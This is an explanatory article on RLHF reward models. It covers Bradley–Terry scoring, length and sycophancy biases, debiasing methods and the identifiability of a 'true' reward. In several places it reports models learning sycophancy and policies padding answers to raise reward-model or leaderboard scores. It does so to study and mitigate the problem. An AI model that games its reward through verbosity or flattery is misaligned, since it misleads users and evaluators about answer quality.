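# Is There a True Reward That a Biased Reward Model Approximates?

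## What is a reward model, and biased compared with what?

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The higher the number, the more people should like the answer. AI developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can choose between two answers. They then train a second language model, called the policy, to write answers that score high. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

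The modern form of the reward model was first developed outside language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to reward with a hand-written formula. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. A recent survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), still gives InstructGPT's three stages as the typical pipeline.

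### How comparisons become a score

In the first stage, people write good answers by hand, and the language model learns to imitate them. The second stage produces the reward model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors (the raters) to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields one label recording which answer the rater preferred. The label doesn't include the rater's reason. It usually doesn't include how much better the answer was either, because developers who ask for that detail tend to discard it before training. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the preferred answer only has to be better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong.

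To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two hang together. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two answers, and r∗(x, y) for the reward of an answer. Then

P(rater picks y₁ over y₂) = exp(r∗(x, y₁)) / [exp(r∗(x, y₁)) + exp(r∗(x, y₂))] = σ(r∗(x, y₁) − r∗(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards split the raters evenly. A difference of 1 gives the better answer about 73% of the choices, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

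The asterisk marks a quantity that nobody observes. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduce it as a hidden reward, "which we do not have access to", that generates the raters' choices. Using the formula means assuming that r∗ exists, so the formula is not evidence for it. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), treats the formula only as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and the score as a stand-in for whatever the raters were responding to in the answers they saw.

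Developers do have the labels. They replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score, and adjust the model until its scores, put into the formula, make the recorded labels as probable as possible. This is logistic regression on differences between scores, and it produces a best-fitting set of scores whether or not any r∗ generated the labels.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The zero point is a convention (Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers their contractors wrote by hand average zero). A score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

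In the third stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Left alone, this would drag the policy towards strange text that happens to score high, far from anything the raters ever compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy, starting model).

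Here r is the learned score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, in which the best policy's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

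### Two answers to one question

Suppose a language model produces two correct answers to a question. Answer A has 400 words and answer B has 150, because A adds background and examples. The reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.4. The difference between the scores, called the margin, is 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65, so the reward model predicts that a rater will pick A about 65% of the time.

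Training can turn this seemingly mild preference into a strong one. With β at 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e⁶, or roughly 400, so whatever the 0.6 consists of will strongly affect what users see.

Is the reward model biased towards A? Many researchers would at least suspect it, because length is one of the three features that they most often call biases:

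- **Length:** longer answers score higher (or, in some newer reward models, lower) for their length alone.
- **Sycophancy:** answers that agree with the user or flatter them score higher.
- **Confident tone:** answers that state things flatly score higher than answers that admit doubt, even when the flat statement is wrong.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings, and found all three problems in every one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied length by training a policy on questions that call for long answers. When they compared its answers with the starting model's answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, and the rest had come from writing longer answers.

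But the same authors say that length "may be a legitimate feature to optimize for", since a longer answer can tell the reader more. The extra 250 words in answer A give background and examples that might help somebody new to the subject. The 0.6 alone doesn't show whether the reward model is responding to the value of the examples, a preference for length itself, or both. Debiasing methods mostly assume both, treating the score as a true reward plus a separate bias that they can subtract.

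### Biased compared with what?

A score is biased only relative to something it ought to have matched. At least three candidates turn up in the literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

1. the labels that raters in fact give;
2. what those same raters prefer on a settled view, once they have read both answers with care and had time to reconsider;
3. what is in fact better, whatever the raters think.

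The labels are the easiest standard to check a reward model against. If enough raters compare A and B and 65% pick A, the model's margin of 0.6 is right and the model is unbiased by this standard, even if the raters' reasons are poor. If only 52% pick A, the margin should have been about 0.08 and the model overrates A. Something like this seems to have happened in the data that Singhal and colleagues studied. Raters and other sources of labels favoured the longer answer only slightly, yet the scores of the resulting reward models correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. The two figures are on different scales, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the models gave length more weight than the labels did.

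With sycophancy, the labels themselves are biased. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested which of 23 features predicted the preferred answer in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though truthfulness also helped. A reward model that gives agreement some extra credit is therefore working correctly by the first standard. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats a systematic bias in the reward as a specification error when a program can check the answer, as with unit tests for code, but as a reflection of people's choices when developers learn the reward from those choices.

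There is also no single set of labels to match. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far answers sided with the user in three datasets of human choices. They then took the share of comparisons won by the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share won by the less agreeable one. When users had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference was +23.4 percentage points among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. Who the raters are and what they are asked to do can apparently change whether the difference is positive or negative. A reward model fitted to one of these groups could therefore look biased to the other.

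The second standard matters because people label in a hurry. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise articles, it mostly copied whole sentences from them, yet raters preferred the results to summaries written by humans. One explanation the researchers offer is that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. They warn that fitting such labels well does not show that the judgements "capture what we really care about". The same could happen with A and B. A rater with forty pairs left skims both answers and picks A because it seems more thorough. Given ten minutes, she would notice that the examples repeat the main point, and she would prefer B. If most raters are like her, a reward model that predicts 65% for A matches their labels, even though most of them would prefer B after a careful reading.

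This kind of gap appears even when a language model does the labelling. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma compared answers using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still put a positive weight on sycophancy. The parallel is limited because a written standard is not the same as a person's settled view, but here we can compare the labels directly with the standard they were supposed to follow.

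The answer that is actually better can differ from both. Raters may think hard and still be wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that confirms a user's mistake to one that corrects it. For this reason, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tests reward models against both 16,038 crowd preference labels and questions whose answers a program can verify.

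Fein and colleagues state their standard for length explicitly. Length should not change the reward when correctness is the same, and it should never cause a wrong answer to score above a right one. They tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer. The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, favoured short answers instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

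A and B are both correct, so under this rule any part of the 0.6 that comes from length alone is a bias. But the rule does not settle the original question of whether background and examples count as length or as content.

For sycophancy, the third standard has become part of the definition. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim calls for correction or resistance. In HH-RLHF, they found a 14.5-point lean towards the more agreeable answer where the user had made a valid factual claim. Another researcher might report that lean as bias, but under Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition it is mostly people preferring correct answers.

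Mathematics problems have an answer key, but there is none for whether A or B is the better answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert puts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish next to the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. We can ask which poem people like, but it is much less clear that there is anything further to get right.

### Three views of the hidden reward

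This leaves open what r∗ is. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, set out the assumptions that the method inherited from older fields. The first is that human preferences and goals exist, and the second is that all of them can be quantified. They note that some behavioural economists doubt even the first. There are three broad views of what r∗ is.

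On the realist view, there is a fact about what raters prefer, or about what is good, and their labels can be wrong about it. On the constructivist view, being asked, or going through a procedure of reflection, creates the preference, so there was no earlier preference for a label to match. On the aggregation view, a group's reward is whatever a chosen rule produces from its members' differing judgements. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's labels already applies such a rule, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens to a hidden social welfare function.

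## How does debiasing subtract a bias from a reward?

Researchers rarely choose between these views of r∗ before they debias a reward model. They write the score as the sum of a true reward and a bias, estimate the bias, subtract it, and treat the remainder as the true reward. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure most fully. Its method needs only a batch of answers that a reward model has already scored, with no new labels or retraining.

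### The sum and its assumptions

Let x stand for a prompt together with one answer to it, and let c(x) be a feature of the answer that a program can measure, such as its length in characters. Huang and colleagues assume that

r(x) = r∗(x) + b(c(x)).

Here r is the score, r∗ is the true reward, and b is a bias that depends on the feature and on nothing else. Two answers of 400 words get the same b, even if one is full of useful examples and the other is padding. The margin between two answers then splits in the same way:

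r(x₁) − r(x₂) = [r∗(x₁) − r∗(x₂)] + [b(c(x₁)) − b(c(x₂))].

Debiasing means estimating the second bracket and taking it away. But anyone can split a known number into two unknown ones in endlessly many ways, so the method needs further assumptions. Huang and colleagues make three:

1. The true margin averages zero whatever the two lengths are. Over all pairs of a 400-word and a 150-word answer, the cases where the long one is truly better and the cases where it is truly worse cancel out.
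2. The data are dense in length, so there are plenty of scored answers near any length of interest.
3. The bias changes slowly with length. A 400-word answer and a 410-word answer get nearly the same bonus.

The method depends mostly on the first assumption, that the true reward has no trend with length. If that holds, any trend in the scores must be bias, and a graph of average score against length is a graph of b (up to a constant). It is harder to say whether preference data could ever confirm the assumption. Huang and colleagues consider it valid for a general set of prompts but accept that it can fail. If every prompt ended with a request to be as concise as possible, for example, the true reward would depend on length.

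They are less clear about what r∗ is. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it was the hidden reward behind the raters' choices. In their sum, it has a subscript that ties it to one particular reward model, and they variously call it "calibrated", "true", "gold" and "oracle". If r∗ is just the part of a given model's score that doesn't vary with length, then 33 reward models have 33 true rewards, and "true" is only a name for that part. If r∗ is the hidden reward behind the raters' choices, the sum is a claim about how the reward model went wrong, and it could be false.

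### Subtracting the bias from A and B

Answer A (400 words) leads answer B (150 words) by 2.0 to 1.4, a margin of 0.6. The simplest version of the method goes like this:

1. Collect the scored answers, to any prompt, that are close to 400 words long, and average their scores. Suppose the average is 1.8.
2. Do the same near 150 words. Suppose the average is 1.0.
3. Take the difference, 0.8, as the estimated length bias in A's favour.
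4. Subtract it from the margin: 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

B now ranks higher, because it scored 0.4 above the average for answers of its length, while A scored only 0.2 above the average for its own.

The predicted share of raters who pick A falls from 65% to 45%. The effect on training is much larger. With β at 0.1, the old margin multiplied the odds of writing A instead of B by about 400, while the new one divides them by about seven. These results follow from two scores and two averages, and nobody checked whether A's examples were any good.

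The window of lengths that counts as "close to 400 words" must be wide enough to contain enough answers for a stable average, but narrow enough that the bias stays roughly constant within it. Huang and colleagues set the window's reach "by intuition" to the average length difference between paired answers, and left a pair uncorrected if fewer than ten answers fell inside the window.

Their preferred version replaces the window with locally weighted regression. For each answer, the algorithm selects some fraction of the dataset, made up of the answers nearest to it in length. It weights each of them by (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is the neighbour's distance in length and D is the distance to the farthest one included. It then fits a straight line of score against length and takes the line's value at the original answer's length. Doing this for every answer gives a smooth curve. The algorithm refits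 the curve several times, each time giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from it, so that a few odd scores don't distort it. The curve replaces the two local averages, and the subtraction is otherwise unchanged. Correcting 300,000 answers takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

Both versions pool answers to different prompts, which is a slight problem because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary for each prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point this out for linear estimates of this kind in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt can change the estimated bias, even though it doesn't change the best policy. If prompts with high scores also happen to have long answers, the method will count the coincidence as length bias.

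Huang and colleagues also let the user multiply the estimated bias by a constant before subtracting it. With a constant of 1, B scores 0.2 higher than A. At 0.75 the two answers tie, and at 0.5 A scores 0.2 higher. The researchers suggest setting the constant from prior knowledge of how reward and length should be related, so the user must already know something about the true reward.

### The same sum in other tools

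Lamparth and colleagues treat several well-known corrections as the same operation, in which the developer estimates how much the score depends on a feature and subtracts that contribution. The corrections differ mainly in where that estimate comes from.

With a fixed length penalty, the developer chooses a constant α, and the corrected reward is r(x) − α · length. Singhal and colleagues used the spread of the rewards to set α in 2023, and later developers have mostly tuned it by hand. Huang and colleagues included a penalty of 0.001 per character in their comparison. At six characters a word, A is about 1,500 characters longer than B, so this penalty moves the margin from 0.6 to −0.9, a much larger margin against A than the regression gave. The effect also depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models. The same penalty made almost no difference to the rankings from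 Eurus-RM-7b, one of the reward models in their comparison.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, build the sum into the reward model, which has two outputs (heads), one for quality and one for length. They fit the Bradley–Terry formula to the total. One extra term in the training objective increases the length head's correlation with length and pushes the quality head's towards zero. Another keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. They then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone. Huang and colleagues assume that true reward has no trend with length, and Chen and colleagues train their quality score to meet that assumption.

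In a test on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations that people wrote and labelled, raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs. Debiasing reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy at predicting the labels fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where raters had preferred the longer answer, but rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had preferred the shorter one. If the raters' labels are the standard, the debiased model is very slightly worse, so the case for using it has to rest on some other standard.

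The Chatbot Arena leaderboard applies the sum to whole language models instead of single answers. Visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into one strength per model. In August 2024 the Arena's organisers at LMSYS added style terms to the fit, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

P(left answer wins) = σ(s_left − s_right + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …).

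Each s is a model's strength, each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature of style, and each w is that feature's weight, estimated from the votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens (word pieces) divided by the total, then rescaled, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The weight for length was 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were all between 0.019 and 0.031.

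Some models moved a long way:

| Model (August 2024) | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus ranks 14th, 8th or 10th, depending on which features count as style. LMSYS says that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". It also warns that length may correlate with real quality, for instance when a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better.

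The list of features has since grown. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji count and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for loading time. The regression handles loading time and emotional tone in the same way. Few people would defend loading time as part of what makes an answer good, but someone who writes to a chatbot after a bereavement may reasonably care about the tone of the reply.

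LMSYS adapted its approach from an automatic benchmark, AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 model compares each language model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The original developers had left length alone because they found that people had similar biases. Then the benchmark became a leaderboard, and verbosity became a way to climb it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length. They fitted

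P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term),

then set the length term to zero and recomputed every win rate. The instruction term allows for some tasks being harder than others for the baseline.

Before the correction, the baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Afterwards, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for a difference was only suggestive (p = 0.07).

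To compare answers at "the same length", the regression predicts the judge's verdict on an answer that keeps all of A's quality and loses only its length. This makes sense if length and quality really are separate terms. No one shows the judge a real 150-word version of A, which would have to lose most of A's examples and might be better or worse as a result.

For validation, Dubois and colleagues used the Arena's uncorrected votes as a "silver standard". Within months, LMSYS decided that those votes needed a length correction too.

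### What Huang and colleagues found

The largest test of the subtraction used RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's benchmark score is how often it rates the better answer higher, averaged over four categories. Huang and colleagues corrected 33 reward models from the leaderboard, using the same settings for all of them, and compared their benchmark scores before and after.

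Applying the fixed penalty and then the regression gave an average gain of 3.11 points, compared with 2.93 for the regression alone and a little over 2 each for the fixed penalty and the simple window average. A few models got worse (five with the regression alone), but by about a point at most, while the largest gain was around 9. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 with the regression, but only to 0.21 with the penalty. Debiasing reversed more verdicts for models with a stronger preference for length, as one would hope.

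The best dial setting on RewardBench was 1.4, well past the point where the correlation with length disappears. Huang and colleagues explain that always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on this benchmark, so an ideal score should slightly favour shorter answers. Their first assumption therefore doesn't quite hold on their main test. Correcting for length and formatting together gained 2.58 points, less than correcting for length alone. They suggest that the two features overlap.

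In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank 184 language models by their answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, then compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. After the regression, all eight rankings were closer to the Arena's length-controlled ranking. Six were also closer to its ordinary ranking from August 2024, while two were further from it.

They also used corrected scores to choose training examples for two language models. With one combination of language model and reward model, using corrected instead of uncorrected scores raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened the average answer from 2,404 characters to 1,867. All these gains come from the original evaluation. Lamparth and colleagues have since re-tested the calibration and argue that benchmark scores of this kind can hide failures.

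### What developers use now

Current practice comes from the tools of 2023 and 2024, and the additive version has become standard on leaderboards. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), style control has been the Arena's default view since May 2025. Arena's *FAQ* still describes a Bradley–Terry rating with extra features for style, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies the same model to a French arena. The size of the length effect is less settled than the formula. *RSI Arena* reports length weights of 0.169 and 0.394 in two rounds of its own votes, compared with the Arena's 0.249, although the uncertainty intervals overlap.

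In training, practice is more mixed, and length bias is still a problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled one model's average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the paper's remedy, which rescales the reward instead of subtracting from it, the average stayed at 1,178. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends leaving the reward unchanged. It changes how training averages over tokens, so that training no longer favors extra words, and adds a hard cap on length.

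Subtraction is still common, though. In their 2026 experiments, Lamparth and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty per 100 tokens. Fein and colleagues subtract the length information detected by a linear probe (a simple detector trained on the reward model's internal activity). On an older reward model, this cut the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several features besides length, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and words that the answer shares with the prompt.

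*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) is more selective, subtracting only part of the trend between score and length. Long answers in its training data are less often correct, so some of the trend is legitimate, and it treats only the rest as bias. The policy's answers grew or shrank depending on the strength of the correction. But the paper evaluates on competition mathematics, where a program can check which answers are correct.

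## Can the data tell quality and bias apart?

The developer has only the scores of answers A and B and perhaps some raters' labels. These are usually consistent with many different ways of splitting the scores into true reward and length bias, and there is no answer key to show how much of the trend between score and length is legitimate.

### The same scores, divided differently

Suppose that the score really is a sum, r(x) = r∗(x) + b(c(x)), where c(x) is the length of the answer. Now take any function h of length. Then

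r(x) = [r∗(x) + h(c(x))] + [b(c(x)) − h(c(x))].

The left bracket is another candidate for the true reward, and the right bracket is another candidate for the bias, since it still depends only on length. The two h terms cancel, so every score stays the same, and so does every probability in the Bradley–Terry formula. Both versions therefore fit the labels equally well. More labels would help the developer estimate the sum, but would not help them divide it into true reward and bias.

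In the running case, answers near 400 words scored 0.8 higher on average than answers near 150 words. Treating the whole 0.8 as bias turned A's lead of 0.6 into a deficit of 0.2. But suppose, with the same data, that half of the 0.8 reflects the fuller content of longer answers. The bias is then 0.4, and A leads by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With β at 0.1, training now multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by about seven, whereas the full correction divided them by about seven.

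More generally, if a share s of the trend is quality, the corrected margin is −0.2 + 0.8s, and the two answers tie at s = 0.25. Huang and colleagues let users multiply the estimated bias by a constant, which is equal to 1 − s. Their best setting on RewardBench was 1.4, which makes s equal to −0.4. They could find this setting only because the benchmark includes labels for which answers are better.

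Methods normally choose one division between quality and bias by assuming that the true margin averages zero whatever the two lengths are. Adding h to the true reward shifts that average by h(400) − h(150) for a 400-word and a 150-word answer. The average stays at zero for every pair of lengths only if h is constant, and a constant changes no margin. The assumption therefore fixes the division, but only by ruling out in advance any average difference in quality between lengths. If the 400-word answers in a dataset really are better than the 150-word ones, the method will record their advantage as bias, and the error will not be visible in its output.

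The choice can greatly change which answers a reward model scores higher without changing its overall accuracy. The benchmark RM-Bench varies the style of answers. In its easy pairs, the better answer also has the richer style, and in its hard pairs, the better answer is plainer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports the effect of applying Huang and colleagues' regression to the reward model FsfairX. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% on the easy pairs and rose from 50% to 80% on the hard ones, while overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

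New labels can show whether the reward model gives length more weight than the raters do. But if the raters also favor longer answers, the labels will reflect that, and someone still has to decide whether it is a preference or a mistake.

### Which gaps in the data matter?

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Rewards learned from choices are often only partly identifiable, but this is sometimes harmless. For example, the reward's zero point for each prompt is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect which policy is best.

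*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as a function from rewards to data. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of that data can tell them apart. This ambiguity matters only if the two rewards lead to different results in the intended use, such as different policies.

They then work out exactly what several kinds of data cannot determine about the reward, in a simplified setting with finitely many situations and actions. They show that noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones, because a rater who always picks the better option reveals only the order of the rewards, while one who makes more mistakes when two options are close also reveals how far apart they are. If raters can compare stretches of behaviour of any length, unlimited noisy choices determine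 the reward of everything that can happen.

That result depends on the mistakes following exactly the logistic pattern in the formula, and Skalse and colleagues say such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly. A rater who gives a bonus b for length violates them, because her choices follow r∗ + b. The data then determine only the sum, and by the test of intended use the remaining ambiguity is harmful. Counting all of the 0.8 as bias, rather than half, changes the odds of writing A instead of B by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

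The developer can close some gaps by asking raters a different kind of question. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that choices of the best of three options can show how people's tastes for different options are correlated, which choices between two cannot. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats the reward for each answer as having an average and a spread. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all pairwise choices unchanged, but adding data on how likely each answer is to clear two fixed quality thresholds closes this gap.

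Neither remedy would obviously help with length bias. A rater who likes long answers for their own sake will tend to pick the longest of three, and will be more willing to say that a long answer clears a threshold. The developer needs to ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on the rater's taste for length.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several explanations fit the data equally well, people often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this fails for human preferences. They describe a person's behaviour as the output of a planner applied to a reward:

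p(R) = π.

The reward R is what the person wants. The planner p is everything that turns wants into actions, including haste, habit and bias. The policy π lists what the person would do in every situation. For a rater, it would contain her choice for every possible pair of answers.

Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows all of π. A wrong guess could be harmful, because whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

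An obvious response is that a planner like that is silly, and that a sensible observer would look for something simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that can write them down (their Kolmogorov complexity). They then give three absurd, or "degenerate", pairs that do very well on this measure:

- **No wants:** the planner always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere. The rater picks A by reflex and wants nothing.
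- **No mistakes:** the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Every slip of the finger was exactly what the rater wanted.
- **Nothing but mistakes:** the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The rater always chooses what she least wants.

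No planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than π itself, because a short program can produce π by applying the planner to the reward. A short program can also build each of the three degenerate pairs from π, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. Simplicity can't even separate a reward from its opposite, because reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

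Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also requires the sensible pair to be more complex than the absurd ones, which they only conjecture. They reason that a sensible account of a person must contain many details about her errors, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and how much it changes what she will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, both between and within cultures, and that nobody has yet found a simple formula for separating wants from errors.

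The additive split is a small case of the same problem. The true reward corresponds to R, while the preference for length and the random noise belong to the planner. Moving h from the bias to the true reward changes both R and the planner but not the behaviour.

One reply is that complexity depends on the programming language, so the sensible pair would be the shortest in a suitable language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. The restriction seems fair, since anyone designing a language to favour the sensible pair would already need to know which pair that was.

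A better reply is that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. For example, most of us assume that someone who fails at an easy task did not want to fail. With raters, it is natural to assume that a choice made after careful reading is better evidence of what they want than a hurried one. These assumptions may be very reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that nobody could have learned them from behaviour alone.

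It might also be enough to assume that people are nearly rational and use the data to correct that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call one attempt of this kind promising, and they hope that a few minimal assumptions and a lot of data will be enough. The Bradley–Terry model is a cruder version that assumes random errors and makes no correction. It works well when errors are random, but a consistent preference for longer answers is not random, so it ends up in the fitted reward as something the raters want.

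None of this shows that raters lack a true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann write of a "true decomposition" that the observer fails to find, and a realist can accept that. But if they are right, a realist needs more than the raters' choices and a preference for simplicity to find the decomposition.

Some debiasing methods still rely on simplicity. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) makes the reward model base its scores on a small number of active factors, and argues that this reduces the weight of biases that run through the whole dataset. It may do so in practice, but length is also a very simple factor, and it predicts many labels. In principle, a preference for few factors could just as easily keep length and drop something harder to describe, such as whether a response's examples are well chosen.

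### What happens if only the length changes?

Researchers can also experiment on the reward model directly. If long answers score higher only because they contain more information, changing only an answer's length should leave its score roughly unchanged.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, use the language model GPT-4o to make such changes. Its rewrites are imperfect. It corrects typos, for example, even when the instruction is to change nothing else. So the researchers rewrite each answer twice. For answer A and its length, the procedure would be:

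1. Ask GPT-4o to shorten A to about 150 words, which gives A′.
2. Ask it to lengthen A′ to about 400 words again, which gives A″.
3. Subtract the score of A′ from the score of A″, and ignore the original A.
4. Repeat this for many answers (starting with the lengthening if the original is short) and average the differences.

GPT-4o has tidied both A′ and A″, so the effects of tidying should cancel. This requires that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score separately from the length and content. The method for testing a bias therefore contains an additive assumption of its own. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under these conditions, then check it by experiment.

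In one check, researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect the reward, so the correct effect was about zero. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite makes it look as if beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct difference of zero. Across the dataset, estimates from double rewrites stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while estimates from single rewrites and simple averages became less accurate as typos increased.

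On several leading reward models, this method gave a much smaller effect of length than comparing the average scores of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of the simpler comparison. If the double rewrite gave an effect of 0.3 for the difference in length between A and B, the other 0.5 of the 0.8 trend would come from things that tend to accompany length. Subtracting 0.3 instead of 0.8 would leave A ahead by 0.3.

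Experiments can therefore measure the effect of length on the score better than the regression can, but they may not show what that effect should be. In the film reviews, typos lower the score by about two points. This is a large causal effect, but few people would call it a bias and subtract it. To call the 0.3 a bias, a developer has to assume that length, unlike spelling, should have no effect.

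The result also depends on what "length" means in the instruction. GPT-4o could shorten A by cutting repetition or by cutting examples. Most people would call a reward for repetition a bias, but a reward for examples may be sensible. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that a different instruction changes a different attribute, and that judging the quality of the rewrites is subjective. Lamparth and colleagues similarly argue that length can contribute to the true reward directly, by making an answer more comprehensive, and indirectly, through features such as hedging and flattery. They conclude that preference data alone don't fully identify which features are spurious.

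### Correcting the labels

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use rewritten answers to change the training data. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one. GPT-4o-mini then wrote longer or shorter versions of the answers with the same content, by adding or removing filler and redundant sentences. It also wrote versions with different content but about the same length, for instance by removing details or substituting information.

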